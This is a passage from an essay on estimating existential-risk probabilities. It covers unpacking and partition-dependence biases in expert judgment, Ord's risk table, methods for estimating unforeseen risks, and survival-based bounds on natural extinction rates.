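A similar problem arises when people judge one possibility against everything else. Brenner and Koehler give the example of five films nominated for an Oscar. Suppose each film has a support of 10. If people gave "some other film" the full support of the four films it contains, each nominee would get 10 / 50, or 20%. But if grouping the four films loses 40% of their support, "some other film" gets only 24, and each nominee gets 10 / 34, or 29%. The five probabilities then add to 147%. This wouldn't happen with only two nominees, because "some other film" would mean one particular film.

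The excess can also grow with the amount of evidence. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky described a murder with five suspects and asked for the probability that each was guilty. The sum of the probabilities exceeded 100% by more when the evidence against every suspect was strong than when it was weak. If the same happens with catastrophes, separate estimates for several risks could all rise as the literature on each one grows, even if the new evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

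### Doctors and unspecified possibilities

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis and two other named diagnoses. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

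Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into three named diagnoses and everything still unnamed, a total of 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell by about half, from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

Forgetting could explain that result, but it's a poor explanation for the next one. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each judged only one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

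- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for between one and ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

The four probabilities add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. The physicians presumably all knew that patients can live for five years, so forgetting that outcome probably doesn't explain the high total.

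People don't seem to just exaggerate the probability of whatever a question is about. When the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students, half of them put survival in hospital at 78% and the other half put death in hospital at 21%. These add up to 99%, and exaggeration would have pushed the total above 100%. An explanation like the credibility one for fault trees, that people take a question as a hint that the possibility in it is a serious one, also seems unlikely. The Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they shouldn't have inferred much from the outcome they were given.

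### The pull towards equal shares

The number of categories on a form can change people's answers, even if the wording doesn't remind them of anything. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). A partition divides all the possible outcomes into categories that don't overlap. Fox and Clemen found that people's answers lean towards giving every category the same probability. They suspect that a typical person starts from equal probabilities, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjusts too little.

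People sometimes divide the possibilities themselves, without a form that does it for them. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives the example of judging whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. People may start from a probability of 1/2 if the question makes them think of "hotter" and "not hotter", or from 1/7 if it makes them compare Sunday with each of the other six days.

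A simple formula shows how this could distort a ranking. If λ is the weight a person puts on equal shares and n is the number of boxes, then

judged probability of a box = (1 − λ) × belief + λ / n

Suppose someone believes that the next global catastrophe has a 60% chance of being an engineered pandemic and a 40% chance of being a nuclear war, and puts a weight of 30% on equal shares. These are the totals for each category:

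| Boxes on the form | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| One for each | 57% | 43% |
| Five for pandemics, one for nuclear war | 67% | 33% |
| One for pandemics, five for nuclear war | 47% | 53% |

The ranking reverses in the bottom row, although the person's beliefs stay the same. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to question experts, calls this tendency "range frequency" bias and notes that it shifts probability from the likelier categories to the others. The bias is therefore also a problem on a form with one box per category, where it shrinks the lead of pandemics in the example from 20 points to 14.

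Partition dependence might explain part of the Stanford result. The short form had three boxes and the long one had six, so an equal share was 33% on the short form and 17% on the long one. The doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% and 16%, close to those equal shares. The match could be a coincidence, and the doctors clearly didn't divide everything evenly, because they gave "none of the above" 50% on the short form. But the experiment changed the number of boxes and the number of reminders together, so it can't separate their effects.

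Experiments that keep the number of answer boxes fixed are more informative. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache and asked whether they would order a brain scan. One version mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and the other added four more. Of the students who saw only sinusitis, 20% said they would order a scan, compared with 32% of those who saw all five diagnoses. The students weren't dividing probability among boxes, so a tendency to give each box an equal share can't have caused the difference.

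Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, found a smaller effect among people who plan searches for missing persons. He showed 32 of them a map and told them about a hunter lost in the woods. Each planner gave the probability that the hunter was inside the search area and the probability that he was outside it. Half then judged five segments of the area one by one, while the rest judged five ways the hunter could have left it. Finally, everyone answered the original two questions again.

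Planners who had thought about the exits raised their probability that he was outside from 19% to 22%. Planners who had thought about the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners showed an unpacking effect. The planners may have wanted to stay consistent with their answers from a few minutes earlier, so the study could understate the effect.

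Random error may explain some of the findings, even without forgetting or equal shares. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) presents a model in which people estimate a probability by recalling cases, and sometimes count a case wrongly. If the chance of miscounting a case is d, the average estimate of a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. If d is 5%, people would estimate a 5% event at 9.5% on average. Dividing that event into five parts of 1% each would raise the total to 29.5%, because people would estimate each part at 5.9% on average.

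In this model, people's estimates for an event and its opposite would still add up to 100%, as they nearly did for the medical students in Toronto. The errors should also cancel out, on average, if you add the estimates for two events and subtract the estimates for "both" and "at least one". The model might fit extinction less well, because it assumes that people miscount past events, and there are no past human extinctions to count.

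### When more detail lowers the estimate

Listing examples of a category can raise or lower the probability people give it. Hill reports that Tversky and Koehler found that people think death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "a natural cause". Hadjichristidis and others, however, found that students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Both lists cover exactly the same deaths as "a natural cause", but heart disease and cancer are more typical natural causes of death than asthma and flu.

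Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) tested this idea on 162 students in Britain and the United States in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. One question was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". A child like Sarah might well hate tarantulas, but probably not horses.

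Across all the questions of this kind, the average estimate was 56.2% for the plain description, 57.3% for the version with a typical example and 44.6% for the version with an atypical one. Two other groups memorised a list of words that included the example and then answered the plain question. Their averages were 55.1% and 55.0%, so the atypical example lowered the estimate only when it was part of the question.

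Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people read a category narrowly, as if it contained only its typical members. Naming a typical member then adds nothing, but naming an unusual one brings in a possibility with very little support. People may also average the support of the parts when they judge by resemblance, and add it up when they judge by frequency. In another study, people thought that Linda, an outspoken and socially conscious woman, was less likely to be "a journalist or a realtor" than to be a journalist, even though every journalist is also "a journalist or a realtor". People didn't make this mistake when asked about a randomly chosen American.

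Support theory as Tversky and Koehler stated it doesn't allow unpacking to lower a judgment, so these results count against it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues would keep its basic idea and suggest ways to modify it. Their evidence isn't overwhelming. They excluded one of their eight questions because students disagreed with them about which example was typical, and the effect was less clear across the remaining seven questions than across the students.

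A long description can lower the probability people give a category as well as raise it. If a question about engineered pandemics mentions a laboratory leak, people may give a higher probability or the same one. If it mentions a far-fetched plot by a lone hobbyist, some may give a lower probability, even though the possibility of such a plot can only add to the total risk.

### From cars to catastrophes

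The mechanics, physicians and search planners in these experiments made inconsistent judgments despite their relevant experience. Hill compared planners who had worked on many incidents with those who had worked on few, and largely ruled out that the experienced ones were less prone to the unpacking effect. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, report that partition dependence is weaker among people with more relevant experience, but they studied how people divide money and choose things to consume, not how they judge probabilities.

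There's less reason to expect experience to help experts on existential risk than any of these groups. A mechanic finds out what was wrong with the car, and a search planner usually finds out where the hunter was, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction. However, people who estimate existential risks often work for weeks with models and written arguments, whereas the experiments mostly recorded quick intuitive answers.

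The question in the fault-tree study was also different. The car had already failed to start, and the students only had to divide the probability among possible causes. A forecast of global catastrophe by 2100 must also include the possibility that no catastrophe happens, which most forecasters give most of the probability. Listing more types of catastrophe does little to unpack that possibility. Unpacking it would require listing ways a catastrophe could fail to happen, such as a treaty that holds or a pathogen that doesn't spread. Conditional questions about the *cause* of a catastrophe, like those on Metaculus, are much closer to the fault-tree task.

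Even a slight pull towards equal shares can greatly inflate estimates of very small risks. Suppose a form has eight boxes, seven for risks and one for "no catastrophe", and someone puts a weight of only 5% on equal shares. Each box then gets 0.625% from this weight alone. A risk the person believes to be 6% comes out at about 6.3%, but one they believe to be 0.01% comes out at about 0.63%, roughly 63 times what they believe. The very low Metaculus forecasts for nanotechnology and climate change suggest that forecasters can avoid this error, at least when they don't have to fill in a single form for all the risks.

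### What assessors can do about it

Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple method that eliminates the unpacking effect. They recommend that doctors unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, but they didn't test whether this works. It works in the example with support values, where pandemics and nuclear war return to 50% each when both are divided into five parts, but only because dividing them raised the support for both to 35. If the support for the five parts of nuclear war totaled only 28, pandemics would get 56%.

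Dividing two categories into the same number of parts, or describing them in the same number of words, therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. It is more defensible to divide both by the same question, such as whether the catastrophe begins by accident or on purpose. Given what Hadjichristidis and colleagues found, the parts should also be about equally typical of their categories.

Asking about frequencies may help a little. Tversky and Koehler report that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. But the fault-tree students were judging frequencies, out of 100 delayed trips, and they still failed to account for most of the missing causes.

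Another remedy is to use several partitions and compare the answers. An assessor could randomly assign experts to a form with five boxes for pandemics and one for nuclear war, or to a form with the reverse. With the numbers from the earlier example, pandemics would get 67% on the first form and 47% on the second. Pandemics have five of the six boxes on the first form and one of six on the second, so the pull toward equal shares creates a gap of λ × (5/6 − 1/6). Setting this equal to 20 points gives λ = 30%. The underlying belief is then (67% − 30% × 5/6) / 70% = 60%, matching the earlier example.

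Real answers won't match the formula exactly, because people differ in how strongly they are drawn to equal shares, and the labels may also remind them of particular risks. But the difference between the answers on the two forms still shows whether the ranking depends on the layout. Assessors should compare the forms before combining anyone's answers, because some pooling rules also depend on how the categories are divided.

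Assessors can also ask people for the probability of the whole category and of each part, then compare the whole with the sum of the parts. Most of Hill's planners gave parts that added up to more than the whole. A mismatch shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The whole may be too low because people forgot some of the parts, or the sum may be too high because they slightly overestimated each part. In the heart attack study, where published frequencies were available, the separate estimates were too high. For existential risks, the best an assessor can do is show people both totals and ask them to explain the gap.

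*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a more mathematical way to reduce partition dependence. In its model, people judge an event's probability by combining the support for that event with a prior belief that all the possibilities are equally likely. If that prior adds the same amount to every answer, subtracting one answer from another removes that amount.

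Suppose a person thinks the next global catastrophe has a 40% chance of being caused by AI, 30% by nuclear war, 20% by pandemics and 10% by anything else. The person answers a series of yes-or-no questions, again with a weight of 30% on equal shares. Each answer is then 0.7 × belief + 15%, because an equal share between two options is 50%, and 30% of that is 15%.

| Is the cause… | Belief | Answer |
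|---|---|---|
| AI? | 40% | 43% |
| Nuclear war? | 30% | 36% |
| A pandemic? | 20% | 29% |
| AI or nuclear war? | 70% | 64% |
| AI, nuclear war or a pandemic? | 90% | 78% |

In the direct answers, nuclear war is only 1.24 times as likely as a pandemic, although the person believes it's 1.5 times as likely. Subtraction gives 64% − 43% = 21% for nuclear war and 78% − 64% = 14% for pandemics. Both probabilities are too low, but their ratio is exactly 1.5, so the method is better suited to comparing categories than to estimating the probability of each. It relies on the pull being equally strong in every question, and could fail if people know much more about one category than another.

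## What the list leaves out

In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a diagram with missing branches gave far too little probability to "all other problems". Lists of existential risks are also incomplete, and nobody has a complete list to check them against. The unlisted remainder is the scenarios that belong to no item on a list. Any comparison that claims to cover all existential risk needs a number, or at least a range, for this remainder.

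Unknown scenarios within the listed categories can change the categories' order, but risk outside all of them can't, even though it may be larger than any one category. Suppose the known scenarios in one category add up to 1% and those in another add up to 0.8%, with no overlaps. If the known scenarios make up 90% of the first category's risk but only half of the second's, the full sizes are about 1.1% and 1.6%. Newer subjects probably have larger gaps, so comparing only known scenarios will tend to understate their relative size.

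Nuclear war had such a gap for almost forty years. Dickens (2020) points out in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* that the weapons existed from 1945, but scientists didn't describe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, until the early 1980s. Ord thinks people in the 1950s were right to worry that nuclear war might end humanity, even though they hadn't found the mechanism. They were in effect allowing for a danger within the category that they couldn't yet describe.

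Broader categories include more of the unknown risks. Stefan Schubert, commenting on Dickens's essay, suggests that few risks may lie outside Ord's categories because some of them are so broad, but that there could still be unknown ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's table in *The Precipice* has a separate row for risks that nobody has foreseen. His numbers are for an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years:

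| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
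| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| **Total existential risk** | 1 in 6 | 17% |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. The "other" row covers specific risks that Ord discusses in the book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists them as dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Only the "unforeseen" row covers risks that nobody has named.

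The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than Ord's total, which is unsurprising with such rounded numbers. AI and engineered pandemics account for 13.3 percentage points of this. As *Critical review of The Precipice* notes, most of the rest comes from the unforeseen and "other" rows. The unforeseen row is about ten times as large as nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and all the natural risks combined.

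Ord cautions that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The unforeseen row could therefore be anywhere from about 1%, half the size of the "other" row, to 10%, as large as his central estimate for AI. The numbers also include his guess about how people will react. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he puts the total at about 1 in 3 if humanity continues to mostly ignore these risks.

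In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of the rows. He thinks climate risk has fallen, because emissions have moved away from the worst path and climate scientists have become more confident that the planet won't respond with extreme warming. He thinks nuclear risk has risen, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of a new arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. For pandemics and AI he sees many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were heavily rounded and none of the risks had moved enough to change them. He didn't discuss the unforeseen or "other" rows.

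### What a number for the unforeseen could rest on

Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural risk is low, even counting risks nobody has discovered. Humans have been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 2 in a billion. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. But surviving the Stone Age is little evidence about the risk from technologies that didn't exist then, and Ord thinks those account for nearly all of the danger. *Anthropogenic existential risk* quotes his estimate that anthropogenic risk over the next century is about a thousand times natural risk.

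Besides Ord's, Dickens found only one published estimate of unforeseen risks. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's number is 33 times as large, but he also gave much higher numbers for most of the named risks. Pamlin and Armstrong put unknown consequences at 20 times the risk from nuclear war, and Ord puts them at 33 times, so they mainly disagree about how dangerous the century is overall. Their agreement about the ratio is weak evidence, since Armstrong and Ord both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

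### The record of discovery

Ord asks readers to imagine that scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks in his book. Scientists discovered nuclear fission only in 1938, and serious discussion of AI and its risks began only in the 1950s. Ord dates the first genetic engineering to the 1960s. The idea that burning fuel could warm the planet goes back to 1896, but few people recognised this warming as a danger before the 1980s.

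We can use his own numbers to see how much such a list would have missed. Excluding the unforeseen row, the named risks in his table add up to 15.7%. The next table shows how much of that total a well-informed person could have named in three different years. It assumes that nobody could have named any of the "other" risks, which is a bit too strict, because people had imagined permanent dictatorships well before 1980.

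| Year | Nameable risks | Their total on Ord's numbers | Share of 15.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Natural pandemics, eruptions, environmental damage and, at a stretch, climate change | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1940 | The same, plus nuclear war | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1980 | The same, plus AI, engineered pandemics, asteroids and stellar explosions | 13.7% | 87% |

To get an estimate for today, assume that the present list covers the same share c of the total risk as the old list did. Then

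unlisted remainder = known risk × (1 − c) / c

With the 1980 share, the remainder is about 2.3%. With the 1940 share it is about 750%, which is impossible. Ord's 3.3% is equivalent to assuming that today's list covers 82% of the risk.

So the method gives a believable answer or an absurd one depending on the starting year. The 1980 figure looks more relevant, because by then people knew about computers and genetic engineering, but it probably makes the list look too complete. A hundred-year forecast made in 1980 would still have more than half its period to run, and someone may yet discover a risk it missed. People can also name a risk without seeing how large it is. Few people in 1980 would have given AI a 10% chance of ending humanity's prospects.

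Ord suggested in the interview that someone should plot when each risk was discovered to see whether we are running out of new ones. He saw no particular sign that we were. The rough count above is a little more encouraging, since the two largest named risks could both have been named by 1980, but it covers very few discoveries.

Dickens argues that the trend points to a large risk from causes not yet discovered. The most recently discovered risks also seem to be the most dangerous, so future discoveries could be worse still. He is no more than 50% confident in this argument. Among the objections he considers is that new risks may only look larger because nobody has gathered the evidence that would lower the estimates. Asteroids, for example, seem a plausible cause of human extinction until you consider how long we have survived alongside them. If the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics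 are too high for the same reason, the 1940 list missed less risk than the table implies.

Dickens isn't convinced by this objection, because modern technology has no precedent and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. He gives more weight to the possibility that AI is a special case. No other technology would replace humans as the most intelligent beings, so an unknown technology may not be as dangerous, and a powerful friendly AI might remove the unknown risks along with the known ones. According to Dickens, Ord's main reason for not going above 1 in 30 was that people will probably take existential risk more seriously by the time new dangers arrive.

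### Good–Turing estimation

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on the probability of unseen things at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes the usual set-up. Someone draws a random sample of n observations from an unknown distribution and wants to know the "missing mass", the total probability of all the types that didn't appear in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is

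missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / n

To see why this works, we can remove one observation from the sample and check whether its type appears among the rest. If it doesn't, the observation would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the type occurs once in the sample, so the share of surprises is the number of types that occur once divided by n. The next observation should be a surprise about as often.

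Suppose a health agency has records of 40 disease outbreaks caused by eleven pathogens. Five pathogens caused 34 of the outbreaks, and the other six caused one each. The estimated chance that the next outbreak comes from a pathogen not in the records is 6/40, or 15%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.618/n, where n is the number of outbreaks, whatever the distribution. With 40 outbreaks, that is a typical error of up to 12 percentage points. With 4,000, it would be about 1 point. Biologists use estimates of this kind to decide how many more genomes to sequence to find most of the genetic variation in a population.

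We have no observations of existential catastrophes, so the formula gives 0/0. Applied to published lists instead, it estimates the chance that the next entry someone writes down will be new. If ten lists had 80 entries in total and eight risks appeared only once, this missing mass would be 10%. It would also be the chance that the next catastrophe is new only if writers mentioned each risk in proportion to its probability, and the earlier comparison of scenario catalogues gives no reason to think they do.

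The other assumptions, that the observations are independent and that the distribution stays the same, also fail. People who compile lists read each other's work, which leaves fewer risks with a single mention and makes the remainder look small. The distribution changes over time, so no sample of technological accidents from before 1940, however large, could have included a nuclear one.

### Capture–recapture

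Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish are in both, then the estimated population is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The same formula works on two lists. Suppose two teams independently list ways an engineered pandemic could start. One finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The teams have found 36 different ways between them, so about four are missing from both lists.

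Suppose that six of the 18 matches exist only because both teams read the same report, and that without it each team would have found six other ways instead. Only 12 would then match, and the estimated total would be 60. The teams would have found 42 of those, leaving 18. Sharing the report therefore cut the apparent remainder from 18 to four. The search can also look nearly complete when it isn't if some scenarios are easy for everyone to think of and others are hard, because both teams find the easy ones and their lists overlap heavily. The result also depends on who decides whether two entries match, since "laboratory leak" and "accident with a modified virus" could be one scenario or two.

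Even a perfect estimate would only give the number of scenarios. The four missing ways to start a pandemic could account for 1% of the category's probability or most of it.

This kind of reasoning works for asteroids. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers think there are about 920 near-Earth asteroids between one and ten kilometres across and have found about 95% of them, which leaves about 46 to find. They estimate how many are left from how the rate of new detections changes over time. The method works because asteroids exist whether or not anyone has thought of them, telescopes can detect the same one repeatedly, and nobody disputes what counts as a separate asteroid. Astronomers also know roughly how often an asteroid of a given size hits the Earth, so they can turn a count of missing asteroids into a probability. The method is much less useful for large comets, which are harder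 to detect because they come from the far reaches of the solar system.

### Imagining scenarios until they run out

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel proposed a procedure that needs no past cases. As Beard and colleagues describe it, an assessor imagines a scenario in which humanity dies out, then considers how representative it is of all possible futures and of the futures that end in extinction. The assessor repeats this with new scenarios until they think the scenarios cover all the ways humanity could go extinct, or at least a substantial portion of them. Finally, the assessor estimates what proportion of all futures end in extinction.

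One way to turn these judgements into numbers is to use the definition of conditional probability. For any scenario that ends in extinction,

P(extinction) = P(scenario) / P(scenario, given extinction)

Suppose an assessor thinks that a certain kind of engineered pandemic causes extinction in 0.6% of all futures, and that these make up 30% of the futures with extinction. This implies a 2% total chance of extinction. The assessor also thinks that a nuclear war followed by famine causes extinction in 0.1% of all futures, and that these make up 10% of the futures with extinction, which implies a total of only 1%. The two totals can't both be right, so the assessor has to reconsider the estimates. A simple list of probabilities would hide this inconsistency.

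Suppose an assessor gives the extinction scenarios they have imagined a combined probability of 1.6%. If those scenarios account for 80% of the total extinction risk, the total is 2% and the unlisted remainder is 0.4%. If they account for only half of it, the total is 3.2% and the remainder is 1.6%. The remainder is four times as large, even though the assessor's estimate for each imagined scenario hasn't changed.

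The procedure therefore depends on a judgement that people seem to make badly, as even the mechanics did with the incomplete fault tree. An assessor may also stop because they've run out of ideas, even though other scenarios are possible. A second person could test the judgement by adding scenarios after the first has stopped, then asking the first how much of the extinction risk the additions represent. If the first assessor answers 15%, their claim to have covered 95% was wrong.

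Beard and colleagues like that the procedure focuses on extinction itself rather than on the processes that might lead to it, but they don't think anyone in the field has carried it out well yet.

### Classifications with no gaps

It is easy to make a list of categories that leaves nothing out. Every catastrophe either begins with a deliberate act or doesn't, so those two categories cover all of them, including ones nobody has imagined. Researchers have looked for more informative lists that are also complete.

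*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) sorts scenarios by the critical system they damage, how the harm spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. A volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact and a nuclear war are separate entries in a list of causes, but all three could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. An unknown event that did the same would already have a place in the classification, and a stockpile of food would help against it too.

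Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort risks by the defences that have to fail. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Any extinction has to get past all three, so

P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

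This also holds for unforeseen risks, so we can check whether a number like Ord's is plausible. The first two factors together are the chance of an unforeseen global catastrophe. In the 2023 Metaculus forecasts, a nuclear catastrophe has about a 2% chance of leading to near extinction, compared with 5% for a biotechnology catastrophe and 55% for an AI catastrophe. If unforeseen catastrophes were like nuclear war, Ord's 3.3% would require a 167% chance of one this century. The required chance would be 67% if they were like biotechnology catastrophes and 6% if they were like AI catastrophes.

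Ord's existential catastrophe differs slightly from near extinction because it also includes permanent dystopias with few deaths. Even so, anyone who accepts his number has to believe either that unforeseen dangers will mostly resemble AI in severity, or that a lot of the risk comes from futures in which people survive but humanity's prospects are destroyed.

The formula doesn't provide any of these probabilities, though. A box labelled "damages the food supply, spreads through trade, gets past regulators" has room for unknown scenarios, but to estimate its probability you still have to guess how many there are and how likely each one is. The unlisted scenarios are now spread across the boxes, where they are easier to overlook than in a row of their own. Giving every box the same probability would be no better, because the answer would then depend on the number of boxes.

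Some of these classifications could also have gaps. A classification by "critical systems" is complete only if its list of systems is complete, and people could depend on a system they haven't noticed. Dickens tried to build a full taxonomy of existential risks and gave up after about a dozen categories. One was "extinction via global loss of motivation to reproduce", which covers many possibilities but doesn't help much with estimating their probability. He concluded that a taxonomy detailed enough to be useful would probably be too large to manage.

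### Credence in ideas nobody has had

Philosophers call a hypothesis such as "something we haven't thought of" a catch-all. Bayes' rule is hard to apply to a catch-all because it requires an estimate of how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. People can often estimate this for a specific hypothesis. For example, if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 45%. But nobody can say how likely eighty years without a catastrophe would be if an undescribed danger existed, because that depends on the danger.

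Abner Shimony proposed setting aside some probability for the catch-all anyway. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of this reserve. John Earman objected that the reserve keeps shrinking, so later ideas start with less and less probability, however good they are. In Ord's table, a newly discovered risk of 2% would reduce the unforeseen row from 3.3% to 1.3%, leaving too little for a second discovery of the same size.

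Wesley Salmon proposed avoiding the catch-all by comparing only hypotheses that someone has stated. With Ord's numbers, this lets us say that AI is a hundred times as large a risk as nuclear war, but not how large either risk is. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn keep the catch-all in the calculation but don't give it a definite value, so any precise result holds only if the truth is among the stated hypotheses. A table of risks could do the same by leaving the unforeseen row without a number and labelling every total "if the list is complete".

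Researchers also disagree about how the old probabilities should change when people become aware of a new possibility, which philosophers call awareness growth. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø defend reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. Suppose there is no reserve and people identify a new risk of 2%. The probability of every old possibility, including the possibility that nothing goes wrong, then falls by a fiftieth. A total risk of 16.7% would rise to 18.3%, but the risk from AI would still be a hundred times as large as the risk from nuclear war. With Shimony's reserve, the total would have stayed at 16.7%.

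Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios shouldn't always stay the same, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. For example, when scientists described nuclear winter, they gave people a reason to raise the probability of extinction from nuclear war but not from a pandemic. Someone who kept the old ratio between the two would have ignored this difference.

Discovering a new risk can also be evidence about how much risk remains unforeseen. Moving the new risk out of the unforeseen row makes that row smaller. But if the risk came as a complete surprise, it suggests that the search so far has been poor and more surprises are likely, so the row could reasonably end up larger than before. If many people searched hard for twenty years and found only minor additions to the list, that would be a reason to lower the estimate for the row.

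## Estimating a category from past events

People have long counted past events in some categories. Geologists count craters and eruptions, and historians count wars and epidemics. Dividing a count by the number of years or opportunities it covers gives a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened. The count for human extinction is zero, but 200,000 years without extinction is still evidence that the annual rate has been low.

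### What humanity's survival rules out

Imagine that humanity faces the same small chance, m, of natural extinction every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving T years in a row is 1 − m multiplied by itself T times. For small m this is almost exactly

P(surviving T years) ≈ exp(−mT)

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this formula to fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 14,000, mT would be about 14.3, and humanity's chance of surviving this long would have been about 1 in 1.6 million. If m were 1 in 87,000, mT would be 2.3 and the chance would have been 10%. They conclude that natural extinction risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

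Survival is most likely if the rate is zero and slightly less likely with each increase in the rate, so it can only provide an upper limit on the risk, and neither rate should be read as an estimate. The 10% is the chance of surviving if the rate were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high.

The ceiling falls if the record starts earlier:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Annual rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
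|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 260,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's estimate for all natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, is just below that.

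The bound covers all natural causes, including unknown ones. If asteroids, eruptions, diseases and something nobody has thought of have annual rates m₁, m₂, m₃ and m₄, the chance of surviving all of them for T years is exp(−(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄)T). The bound therefore applies to the sum of the rates, which no single natural category can exceed. Fossils of other species give similar results. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the highest estimate for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years, and that the median species of early human or close relative lasted about 620,000 years. Both figures imply extinction rates within the bound from 200,000 years of human survival.

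Past survival is much weaker evidence about the risk from new technologies. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. An annual extinction risk of 2.9% (2.3 / 80) would leave a 10% chance of surviving that long, and would make extinction within a century 94% likely. Survival so far therefore rules out only very high levels of nuclear risk, and it rules out almost no level of risk from a technology that is three years old.

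The bound also assumes that natural hazards haven't become more dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's objection that the bound ignores how these hazards could interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. For example, air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but point out that the bound still limits such claims. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they were, or 870 times on the strictest bound.

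### Asteroids and volcanoes

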